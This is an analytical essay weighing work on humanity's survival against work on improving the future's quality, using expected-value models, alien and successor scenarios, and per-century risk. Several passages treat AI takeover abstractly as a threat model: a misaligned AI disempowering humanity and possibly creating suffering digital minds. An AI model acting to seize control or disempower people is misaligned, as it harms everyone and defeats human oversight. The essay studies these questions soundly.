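Suppose that events will probably follow their ordinary course, with a probability of 94%, and that humanity would then have a 2% chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. Three unusual events could improve its chances: a war that destroys most computer-chip factories, a coup whose leaders halt AI development, and a strictly enforced treaty. Each has a probability of 2% and would raise the chance of survival to 50%. The overall chance of survival is then

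0.94 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.0488

and the unusual events account for 0.03 of this, or 61% of the surviving worlds, although there is only a 6% chance that any of them happens. If the chance of survival on the ordinary course were 90% instead, they would account for just 3%.

It is hard to plan for such strange worlds. If a war destroyed the world's chip factories, earlier economic trends would be a poor guide to what came next. Survival can also be evidence about moral questions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human intelligence depends on something machines can never have. They give humanity a 90% chance of surviving if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. They also think digital minds would have a 10% chance of being conscious in the first case and 60% in the second, or 50% overall. Given survival, the chance that human intelligence depends on something machines can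 never have rises from 20% to 69%, and the chance that digital minds would be conscious falls to about 25%. Work on the rights of digital minds then looks about half as likely to matter as before.

The surviving worlds may also differ greatly from each other, so the same reform could help in some and do harm in others. Suppose that, in the example, a reform giving governments more control over AI companies raises the value of the future by 0.005 on the ordinary course and by 0.02 after a treaty, lowers it by 0.03 after a coup, and has no effect after a war. If survival on the ordinary course is likely, the reform improves surviving futures by about 0.005 on average. If survival on that course is unlikely, the reform makes them very slightly worse on average, because the harm after a coup outweighs the benefits in other worlds. People who disagree about the relative chances of a coup and a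 treaty will therefore disagree about whether to support the reform.

Finally, whatever saved humanity may have undone earlier work. Laws and institutions built today could disappear in a war or a coup. Suppose a reform has a 90% chance of lasting if humanity survives in the ordinary way and a 10% chance of lasting through any of the three unusual events. It then lasts in about 87% of surviving worlds when ordinary survival is likely, but in only 41% when ordinary survival is unlikely. The chance of survival is also about 18 times lower in the second case. Together, these differences make the reform about 38 times less valuable, but the product S × F includes only the factor of 18 unless the estimated gain in F accounts for the chance that the reform is lost.

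A low chance of survival doesn't always have these effects. If a pessimist mainly worries that alignment may be too hard, the surviving worlds could be quite ordinary except that alignment turned out to be easy. Someone who sees only one realistic way to survive, such as a moratorium on advanced AI, may also be able to picture the surviving worlds fairly well. They could work now on the terms of the moratorium, including how it might end and who would control AI afterwards. The agreement that saved humanity would then preserve their work instead of undoing it.

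## When catastrophe is not worth zero, or survival is worth less than zero

Preventing a catastrophe secures one future and gives up another, the one that would have followed the catastrophe. The product S × F treats that second future as worthless. If Z is its expected value, the full expression is

EV = S × F + (1 − S) × Z

and each unit of survival probability is worth F − Z instead of F. With F at 0.1 and Z at 0.03, work on survival is worth 30% less than the product implies. With Z at −0.03, it is worth 30% more.

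Work on quality still adds S to expected value for each unit of F, whatever Z is. A third kind of work, making catastrophes less bad, now adds 1 − S for each unit of Z. When S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and Z is 0.03, raising F by one percentage point adds 0.008, raising Z by a point adds 0.002, and raising S by a point adds only 0.0007. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell mention one such project, choosing the goals that developers try to give an AI so that the AI would produce a good future even if it disempowered humanity. They think hardly anybody is interested in such work.

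Their definition rules out a Z as high as 0.03, because it counts any future outside the near-zero band as survival. But many people estimate S by asking how likely humanity is to avoid extinction or an AI takeover, and those events could leave much more value or disvalue than that band allows.

### Another species on Earth

If a pandemic killed every human, another species might still build a civilisation. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that pathogens spread less easily between distantly related species, and there would be hundreds of millions of years for a new technological species to evolve. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of this happening at more than 50%, but no higher than 90%.

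Let p be the probability that another civilisation replaces humanity's, and k the new civilisation's value as a multiple of F. Then Z = p × k × F, and a unit of survival probability is worth F × (1 − p × k). If p is 60% and the new civilisation would be half as good as a human one, survival work loses 30% of its value, whatever F is.

The value of k is harder to estimate than p. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that a replacement would probably be worse, because the values people would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Their argument is reasonable, but if human civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what is feasible, another species might match that without much difficulty. A replacement would also start later, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, a delay of a hundred million years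 loses about 10% of a billion-year future.

Tyler John wondered whether anyone could pass human values on to such a species, perhaps by leaving it Bentham's complete works and a language model on a rugged solar-powered laptop. He thought the idea might be worth one person's time.

### Aliens who would use the same resources

Aliens might also settle the part of space that humanity would have settled. MacAskill and Trammell put the chance at about 50% if no intelligent life from Earth settles it. They measure value by the difference that Earth-originating life makes, so anything that life takes from aliens counts against its value.

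Before accounting for aliens, let f be the expected value of a surviving future and f* the value of the best feasible one, so that F = f/f*. Let A be the fraction of Earth's potential resources that aliens would, on average, use if Earth's civilisation were absent. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split the contested resources evenly, that both would use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. They conclude that

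F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

Their assumptions seem to imply a different formula. If both civilisations exist, Earth's gets 1 − A/2 of the resources and the aliens get A/2. Both use them equally well, so the total value is f. If Earth's civilisation is absent, the aliens get A, which is worth fA. The difference that Earth's civilisation makes is therefore f − fA, or f(1 − A). In the best feasible future, it uses its own share perfectly while the aliens use theirs as before, which gives

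f*(1 − A/2) + fA/2 − fA = f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2

and so

F = f(1 − A) / (f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

The published formula subtracts what the aliens lose but not what Earth's civilisation loses by sharing. The case of A = 1 shows the problem. If aliens would have used everything, and used it just as well, Earth's civilisation makes no difference on average, so F should be zero, but the formula leaves half of f in the numerator.

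The conclusion that aliens lower F still holds after the correction. The published formula subtracts the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1, which always reduces it. The corrected formula gives an F below f/f* whenever f is less than f* and A is above zero, and this F is always lower than the published formula's. In the table, f is 0.1 and f* is 1.

| A | F, published | F, corrected | Value of a point of survival, compared with no aliens | Value of a given improvement in how humans use resources, compared with no aliens |
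|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 8.9% | 8.7% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 6.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.84 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 16% | 58% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The last two columns are a better guide to priorities than F, because the value of the best feasible future shrinks too. At A = 0.5, F falls by less than a third, but an added point of survival probability loses half its value. Improvements in quality lose a quarter of their value, since they apply to whatever share of resources humans keep. Improving quality therefore becomes 1.5 times as valuable relative to improving survival.

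The row for 0.84 uses an estimate, cited by Maxime Riché in Tremlett's symposium, that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of humanity's cosmic resources. Riché said the estimate holds if one assumes evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about similar agents elsewhere. MacAskill thought that replacement by aliens would cut the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed unless intelligent life turns out to be more common than he expected.

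The assumption that aliens would do as well as humans is more controversial. Riché defended it by arguing that nobody knows enough about how a civilisation's ancestry affects its distant future to predict a difference. MacAskill found this hard to reconcile with the belief that people today can change how good their own civilisation becomes. If they can raise its value, it was unclear to him why alien civilisations should have the old value instead of the new one. He preferred to compare Earth's prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random. Riché answered that the problem is small if people can change the value by less than about 1%. But that would also leave little to gain from work on quality, which was supposed to look better once aliens were considered.

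### AI successors

An AI that took over might create something of value, nothing at all, or a great deal of suffering. The symposium's participants disagreed about whether it would be conscious. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs. Greg Colbourn doubted it, because AI shares no biology or evolutionary history with humans, and David Manheim thought non-conscious systems would be simpler and more useful to build.

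Fin Moorhouse replied to Colbourn that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was some kind of simple worm. If the worm was not conscious, consciousness evolved more than once, and if it was, a thousand or so nerve cells may be enough to produce it. Colbourn accepted this as a fair point. The example weakens the argument from shared ancestry, but octopuses evolved to survive in a body, so they are limited evidence about consciousness in software.

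The presence of consciousness also doesn't determine whether Z is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a misaligned AI might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools, with no concern for their welfare.

Even an AI that felt nothing could make Z negative by displacing aliens. Under the even split, an AI with no value of its own that spread through space would take resources worth fA/2 from them. With f at 0.1 and A at 0.5, Z is −0.025, while a surviving human future makes a difference of 0.05. Preventing the takeover is then worth 0.075 per unit of probability, 1.5 times as much as preventing an extinction that leaves the region to the aliens.

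A future worth −0.025 is outside the near-zero band, so the takeover would count as survival. Work to prevent AI takeover would then count as work on quality, and MacAskill and Trammell don't want to strengthen the case for quality just by relabelling. When comparing the two kinds of work, they suggest measuring value relative to a takeover by a non-sentient AI that spreads and has a worthless goal.

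They add that aliens still lower F on this baseline, but that doesn't seem to follow. If the AI would share with aliens as evenly as humans would, the aliens get the same resources either way. An average human future is then worth f(1 − A/2) and the best feasible one f*(1 − A/2), so F is f/f*, the same as without aliens. Aliens lower F only if a worthless AI would leave them more than humans would.

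### The extinction of all intelligent life from Earth

The *Discussion Thread* explains that the March 2025 debate defined extinction this broadly because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. Moorhouse noted that his risk estimate of well under 1% limits how large the problem can be. If the risk is 0.5% and F is 0.1, eliminating it adds only 0.0005.

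MacAskill's 1–5% depends on no other technological species evolving afterwards. One commenter pointed out that the disaster would have to happen before anyone built self-sufficient AI, and presumably could not be an AI takeover. That leaves engineered pandemics as the main candidate. According to Mogensen, Ord attributes about a fifth of this century's total existential risk to them, or roughly 3%. Even if every such pandemic killed all humans, a 50–90% chance that intelligence evolves again would reduce the risk of permanent loss to about 0.3–1.6%. MacAskill's upper figures therefore require other disasters, a higher risk of pandemics, or a lower chance of re-evolution than he gave. If that chance were only 10%, as someone with Mogensen's doubts might think, the risk would be almost 3%.

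Changing which outcomes count as catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a safety programme, can greatly change the ratio of scale even though the world stays the same. Suppose humans control the future with probability 80%, AI controls it with probability 18%, and no intelligent life remains with probability 2%. Suppose also that human futures are worth 0.1 on average, AI futures 0.03, and the empty future zero.

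| What counts as catastrophe | S | F | Z | Expected value | Gain from perfect quality, divided by gain from eliminating catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only total extinction | 0.98 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.0854 | about 510 |
| Total extinction or AI takeover | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.0854 | about 49 |

The ratio is ten times higher in the first row because preventing an AI takeover counts there as improving quality. Yet moving one percentage point of probability from AI control to human control adds 0.0007 in both rows. A ratio of scale therefore means little until its author says whether a takeover counts as survival or catastrophe.

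MacAskill proposed replacing the two-way choice with four kinds of work. In this example, their values are as follows.

- Ensuring there is a future at all: a point of probability moved from extinction to an average surviving future is worth about 0.0009.
- Making human control more likely: a point moved from AI control is worth 0.0007.
- Making human-controlled futures better: a point of value is worth 0.008.
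- Making AI-controlled futures better: a point of value is worth 0.0018.

This avoids the argument over what counts as survival, but some borderline cases remain. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, descended from brain scans and psychologically much like people today. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is might also consider radically altered descendants a loss, while someone concerned with values might accept them if they had changed for good reasons.

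### When an average future would be bad

Raising S does good only if F is greater than Z. If catastrophes are worth zero, F must be positive. Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) makes the same point by splitting the future's value in each period into the probability of reaching it, the number of beings alive and the average value of their lives. If that average is negative, increasing the probability or the number generally makes things worse.

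A pessimist could still want humanity to survive if the alternative were worse. Suppose F is −0.02, and extinction would have a 60% chance of leading to another civilisation worth −0.05. Z is then −0.03, and survival is better by 0.01. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this kind of reasoning to argue that the possibility of replacement should make pessimists considerably more favourable to preventing extinction, and optimists moderately less so. With a 60% chance of replacement, however, the other civilisation has to be more than 1.67 times as bad as the human one for survival to be better. The claim that human values are closer to one's own makes it plausible that the other civilisation would be worse, but doesn't establish how much worse.

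F can also be positive when some surviving futures are terrible. An F of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that a quarter are worth 0.6, 5% are worth −1, and the rest are worth nothing. In the second case, turning half of the terrible futures into empty ones raises F to 0.125, which does as much good as eliminating a 20% risk of catastrophe. In the first case, there are no terrible futures to prevent. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, argues that the shape of the distribution explains much of the disagreement about priorities. People who see a significant chance of very bad futures will work on preventing those, whatever the relative odds of extinction and a good future. People who think bad futures are unlikely but good ones vary hugely in value will try to bring about the best ones. OscarD found no strong arguments for any particular shape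 and suspects that people rely mostly on intuition.

### Is the average likely to be positive?

The main argument for a positive F is about what powerful people in the future will want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare their preferences with those we would have after ideal reflection. The two might agree, or future people might care about things we would consider neutral, but it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we would consider bad. The resources they use deliberately should therefore produce more good than harm.

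But harm doesn't have to be intentional. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to make animals suffer. Sittler notes that people killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds whose rapid growth causes lifelong suffering. Powerful beings could probably end their own lives or stop having descendants if existence became unbearable, but the powerless would not have that choice. If future societies are selfish and find suffering economically useful, the powerless could greatly outnumber those who live well.

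Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that minds built as tools might suffer. They argue that even a little altruism could outweigh this suffering, because minds that altruists designed for happiness might gain far more welfare per unit of resources than minds built as tools would lose. Whether it would depends on how much of the future altruists control. By the same reasoning, minds that sadists designed to suffer could add far more suffering per unit of resources, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such minds to be much rarer than those designed for happiness.

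Projecting the present into space gives no clear answer either. In their rough model, the total value is positive if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons and negative if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. The square-root rule gives far more weight to small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad. Under that rule, an animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a hundredth of a human instead of a ten-thousandth.

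Survival gives later generations the valuable option of not settling space if settlement turns out to be bad, but people today cannot safely rely on them to make that choice. A civilisation wise and unselfish enough to refuse would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while an indifferent or malicious one would go ahead. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future with a 90% chance of being worth between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

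Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, which would raise F even for someone who sees no value in creating happy lives. The independent researcher Michael St Jules thinks, roughly, that we have reason to avoid creating bad lives but no reason to create good ones. On that view, the lives that survival adds can never make F positive, so the case for survival depends on existing people and on what their descendants could do for others.

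Mogensen gave an argument against this in Tremlett's symposium. Suppose one person has a welfare of 5 in every outcome, and consider four possible additions:

- A: one person at −2.
- B: two different people at 2 each.
- C: the person from A and one from B, both at 2.
- D: the same two people as in C, at −2 and 6.

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels. C and D contain the same people and have the same total, so a utilitarian would rank them equally too. But D is A with an extra happy person, so if creating happy people is neutral, D is no better than A. Then B is no better than A either, even though B replaces a miserable life with two good ones. Lukas Gloor rejected a single ranking that covers both existing and merely possible people. The argument fails without such a ranking, but then the future may have no expected value to use as F.

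### A limit on good but not on bad

Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit may have a special reason to fear survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which beings in agony fill the solar system. A technology might either end this civilisation painlessly before the horror begins or make it ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper says to use it if that chance is below 10%, which appears to be a slip.) MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that badness keeps growing in this way, even if a utopia ten times the size is far less than ten times as good.

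Suppose a utopia in one solar system is already close to the upper limit of value, while there is no limit to how bad suffering can be. Filling all 10²² reachable star systems with misery would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of this is greater than about one in 10²², survival has negative expected value.

MacAskill and Assadi use this result as an objection to the view that good futures are easy to reach, not as a recommendation. One of the main attractions of an upper limit is that it stops tiny chances of enormous good from dominating every decision, but without a lower limit, tiny chances of enormous harm dominate instead. Aliens or AI could also create an inferno, so Z would be hugely negative too. Whether survival is good would then depend on whether humanity is more likely than its replacements to create one, and nobody can estimate the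 difference between two such small probabilities.

### Whether improving quality is the safer choice

Raising F by one unit adds S to the expected value whether F is positive or negative, so improving the quality of the future seems a more robust aim than survival. Sittler gives pessimists another reason to pursue it. If one group tries to make extinction more likely while another tries to prevent it, their efforts partly cancel out. Both would do better to put the cancelled effort into improving the future, and pessimists could offer to accept expansion into space in return for more concern about suffering. Attempting to cause extinction would also violate the preferences of a great many people.

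For someone who simply maximises expected value, doubt about the sign of F is not an extra reason to avoid survival work, because F already averages in the possibility of harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance that surviving futures average 0.2 and a 40% chance that they average −0.05. F is then 0.1, and raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.001, just as it would be if F were known to be 0.1.

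Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that preventing a specific disaster this century seems easier than reliably influencing the world millions of years from now. They also point out that work against extinction helps prevent smaller global catastrophes. They estimate, very roughly, that this increases the work's long-term value by about half, because a civilisation recovering from such a catastrophe might have worse values or develop AI more recklessly. These effects, together with better international coordination, could make the work worthwhile even for some people who expect little from the future. But the added value comes mostly from making the future better, and they accept that people may yet find equally effective ways to do that directly.

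Quality work is also less robust than it sounds. Raising F is good whatever its sign, but a particular reform might lower it. When S is 0.8, a reform certain to raise F by a percentage point is worth 0.008. A reform with a 60% chance of raising F by a point and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount is worth only 0.0016. That is still more than a percentage point of survival, which is worth 0.001 when F = 0.1 and Z = 0. But if the chance of success falls to 55%, the reform is worth 0.0008, less than the point of survival.

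## Later risks and improvements that fade

A civilisation that survives this century must also survive every later one. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a one in five billion chance of lasting a hundred. The product S × F leaves out these later dangers on the assumption that nobody alive today can change them. It also rests on the assumption that an improvement in the future's quality lasts as long as the future does.

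### A constant risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad explores what later risk does to the value of survival in *High risk, low reward*. In the paper's simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

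V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, if the risk is 20% per century, and 999v if it is 0.1%. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, credits the model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. A world that survives gets this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

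f × r × v/r = f × v

and r has dropped out. Halving the risk is worth 0.5v whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, halving it removes ten percentage points, but the world it saves can expect only five centuries. At 2%, halving it removes one point and saves a world that can expect fifty. Lower risk in every century leaves less to avert now and a longer future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

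Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v. Thorstad uses this result against the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Many people who make that claim also think the risk is very high, and expect the high risk to support it. In this model, high risk doesn't support the claim, and it makes each percentage point of survival worth less. A percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century, compared with 0.5v if it is 2%.

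Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if value per century stays constant or grows in one of three ways. Cubic growth roughly describes a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a steady speed.

| Value of the Nth century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
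|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds far more value when the risk is low than when it is high. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about the paper, Thorstad concludes that, under linear growth, someone who thinks the risk is 100 times greater than another person does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it.

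Later risk can also change whether a particular project is cost-effective. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, and their most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds a total risk of 20% per century and assumes the programme affects only this century's risk. The cost rises to $250 per year of life, because the expected future if humanity survives this century falls from 10,000 centuries to 5. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

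Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom's calculation assumes that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. It is correct only if a world that survives this century also survives the next ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the world would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century.

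### Halving the risk or raising quality by 1%

A permanent 1% rise in quality adds 1% to the value of every century, so in Thorstad's simplest model it is worth 0.01 × v(1 − r)/r. In the same model, halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v, whatever the value of r.

| Risk per century | Halving this century's risk | Permanent 1% rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 0.04v |
| 2% | 0.5v | 0.49v |
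| 1% | 0.5v | 0.99v |
| 0.1% | 0.5v | 9.99v |

Halving the risk does as much good as the rise in quality when (1 − r)/r is 50, at a risk of about 2%. It does more good at higher risks and less at lower ones.

This seems to contradict MacAskill, who told commenters that later risk reduces the value of survival and of quality equally and so doesn't affect the comparison. But the table changes this century's risk and all later risks together. To separate them, let q be this century's risk and r the risk in each later century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − q) × v/r, and the two gains are

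halving this century's risk: 0.5 × q × v/r

a permanent 1% rise in quality: 0.01 × (1 − q) × v/r

Both gains contain v/r, so later risk scales them by the same factor. Whatever r is, they are equal when q is about 2%, and when q is 20%, halving it is worth 12.5 times as much as the 1% rise. The whole shift in the table therefore comes from the fall in this century's risk, and MacAskill is right under his assumptions.

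Later risk still affects whether either gain is large compared with helping people alive today. If both q and r are 20%, the gains are 0.5v and 0.04v. The present century is then a substantial part of the total value at stake, so the derivation of S × F can no longer leave out the near-term part of expected value. The derivation also assumes that a future that ends early is worth almost nothing, which is false here because nearly all the expected value lies in the next thirty centuries. The comparison between survival and quality still works if F is the average value of all futures that survive this century, however long they last.

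### Actions that make later centuries safer

One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that the real goal is existential security, a lasting reduction of existential risk to a very low level. Reaching it is much harder than surviving until 2100, so the probability of survival in this stronger sense may be far below its maximum.

The objection is easiest to assess if we put later survival, L, back into the product. Suppose S is 0.8, L is 0.5 and F is 0.1, so the expected value is 0.04. Raising S to 1 would add 0.01, raising L to 1 would add 0.04, and raising F to 1 would add 0.36. Raising quality, F, still adds 36 times as much as raising this century's survival, S, as MacAskill says. But the commenter is right that later survival is a bigger problem in this example than survival this century, and S × F cannot represent work to improve it.

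Such work would be very valuable if anyone could do it. With q at 20% and a later risk of 1% per century, the future is worth 80v. Cutting the risk in every later century by a tenth would add 8.9v, almost as much as the 10v from halving this century's risk. Thorstad doubts that people today can lower risk for that long, since the institutions they set up would have to last, or produce successors, for millions of years. Protection that lasts only a few centuries is worth much less. In the simplest model, eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds only N × v.

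MacAskill says he assumed fixed later risk for simplicity, and that efforts to reduce it would look more like work on quality, such as making human decisions wiser and more reflective. On this view, adding L to the comparison strengthens the case for such work. Another commenter thought that settling other planets was a much better route to security than trying to increase wisdom. If each of n settlements has an independent chance p of dying out in some period, the chance that they all die out is pⁿ. Suppose each faces a risk of 0.2% a year, and four settlements give only as much protection as two independent ones. If survivors immediately replace any settlement that is lost, the chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 67%, compared with practically zero for a single settlement.

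Space settlement is not an attempt to improve quality, so MacAskill's generalisation has at least one exception. Its importance depends on whether the settlements would fail independently. Thorstad accepts that they would in the case of asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk this century from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six overall. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI that could defeat everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

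Later risk also doesn't cancel out if saved worlds stay more dangerous than other surviving worlds. Forethought counts this as a further point in favour of improving quality. If saved worlds face a later risk of 2% per century instead of 1%, their expected future is half as long, and an extra percentage point of survival is worth half of what the product implies.

### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilisations that discover how to destroy themselves before they learn restraint, with some perishing and the rest reaching safety.

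Thorstad models this as N centuries at risk r, followed by a permanent low risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of a future at the low risk. The first term is never more than v. In the second, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

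| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Survival work can therefore be enormously valuable even when the current risk is high, but only if the danger is brief and almost no risk remains afterwards. A person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but can expect a long life after that, has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If the same daily risk continued all year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

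MacAskill expects a very long future if humanity survives the next century. He quotes Carl Shulman's reasons for thinking that risk will approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation could make civilisation immune to biological threats. Local production would let supply chains regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

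Shulman also argues that the future's expected length is high even for someone unsure how large the later risk will be, citing the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century. A world that survives this century can then expect to last another 5 centuries at the higher risk or 10,000 at the lower, which averages to about 5,000. Averaging the two risks first would give a risk of about 10% and an expected future of only 10 centuries. Even if the lower risk had a probability of just 1%, the average would be about 105 centuries, 21 times as long as if the risk were certainly 20%.

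Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting safety and finds each inconclusive. One is the hope for more space settlement, which does little against the largest risks in the near term. Another is the hope that humanity will grow wiser, which Sagan and Ord have both expressed. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. For example, a united humanity would care about everyone's survival and not just one nation's, but this would multiply the number of people considered by only twenty for a country with 5% of the world's population, and by less than seven for India or China. Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by far more than that.

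The third reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption increases risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. A society that allocates its resources optimally may then move workers and research into safety fast enough to push risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the largest risks come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Societies also don't allocate resources optimally, because safety benefits every country and each has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

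These are good objections to the three arguments, but they leave much of Shulman's case unanswered. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, on which Shulman partly relies. Thorstad calls the hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 version of the paper, but by Weitzman's reasoning a probably false hypothesis can still account for most of the future's expected length. To establish that the value of survival is low, Thorstad would need to show that a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety is very unlikely.

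### Improvements that do not last

Quality work faces a problem of its own, because an improvement may disappear while civilisation continues. Suppose that risk is 1% per century and that a 1% rise in quality loses a tenth of its remaining effect each century. Instead of 0.99v, it is worth

0.01 × v × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09v

Fading works like an extra risk to the improvement but not to civilisation, so the improvement's value no longer grows in proportion to the length of the future. In the next table, this century's risk is 20% and only the later risk varies.

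| Later risk per century | Halving this century's risk | Permanent 1% rise in quality | 1% rise that fades by 10% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 0.04v | 0.029v |
| 1% | 10v | 0.8v | 0.073v |
| 0.01% | 1,000v | 80v | 0.08v |

The ratio between the first two gains is 12.5 in every row, but halving the risk is worth about 17 times as much as the fading improvement in the top row and about 12,500 times as much in the bottom one. Later risk therefore affects the comparison once improvements fade. The safer the distant future, the less a temporary improvement is worth relative to survival, because a rescued civilisation keeps producing value long after the improvement has gone.

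An improvement can also lose its effect if the same change would eventually have happened anyway. A reform that only brings a change forward by two centuries makes a difference for those two centuries, even if the reformed institution lasts forever.

Weitzman's reasoning also applies to fading. Suppose an improvement has a 10% chance of lasting as long as civilisation does and otherwise fades as before. At a later risk of 0.01%, the chance of permanence adds 8v to its expected value, and the other 90% adds only 0.07v. So when the future is long, an improvement is worth roughly its value if permanent times the probability that it is permanent. If all quality work had a 10% chance of lasting, MacAskill's ratio of scale would fall from 36 to about 3.6. Quality would lose its advantage if that chance were below about 3%.

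### Whether values and institutions wash out

Andreas Mogensen raised this worry in Tremlett's symposium. He argued that extinction is permanent and that survival may also be very stable if the time of perils hypothesis is true, while changes to values and institutions seem much more likely to fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much and said the answer might depend on what counts as lock-in.

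Scepticism about lasting change weakens part of the case for prioritising existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the right rule is to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. This rule is narrower than Maxipok and would not justify work on AI alignment, because an AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. A sceptic can object to an AI takeover on long-term grounds only by predicting that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one.

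In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that prediction, though he declines to judge whether a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. A sceptic could answer that human-led futures resemble each other much more than they resemble a future led by AI. That would justify opposing an AI takeover, but the sceptic would also be conceding that an event this century can permanently change what kind of civilisation exists.

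A change matters in the very long run only if history could easily have gone otherwise, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and people can predict whether it is good or bad. Most past changes seem not to have lasted that long. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. History has kept changing because people died, failed to pass on their exact values, and lost power to rivals or new inventions. Advanced technology could remove all of these causes.

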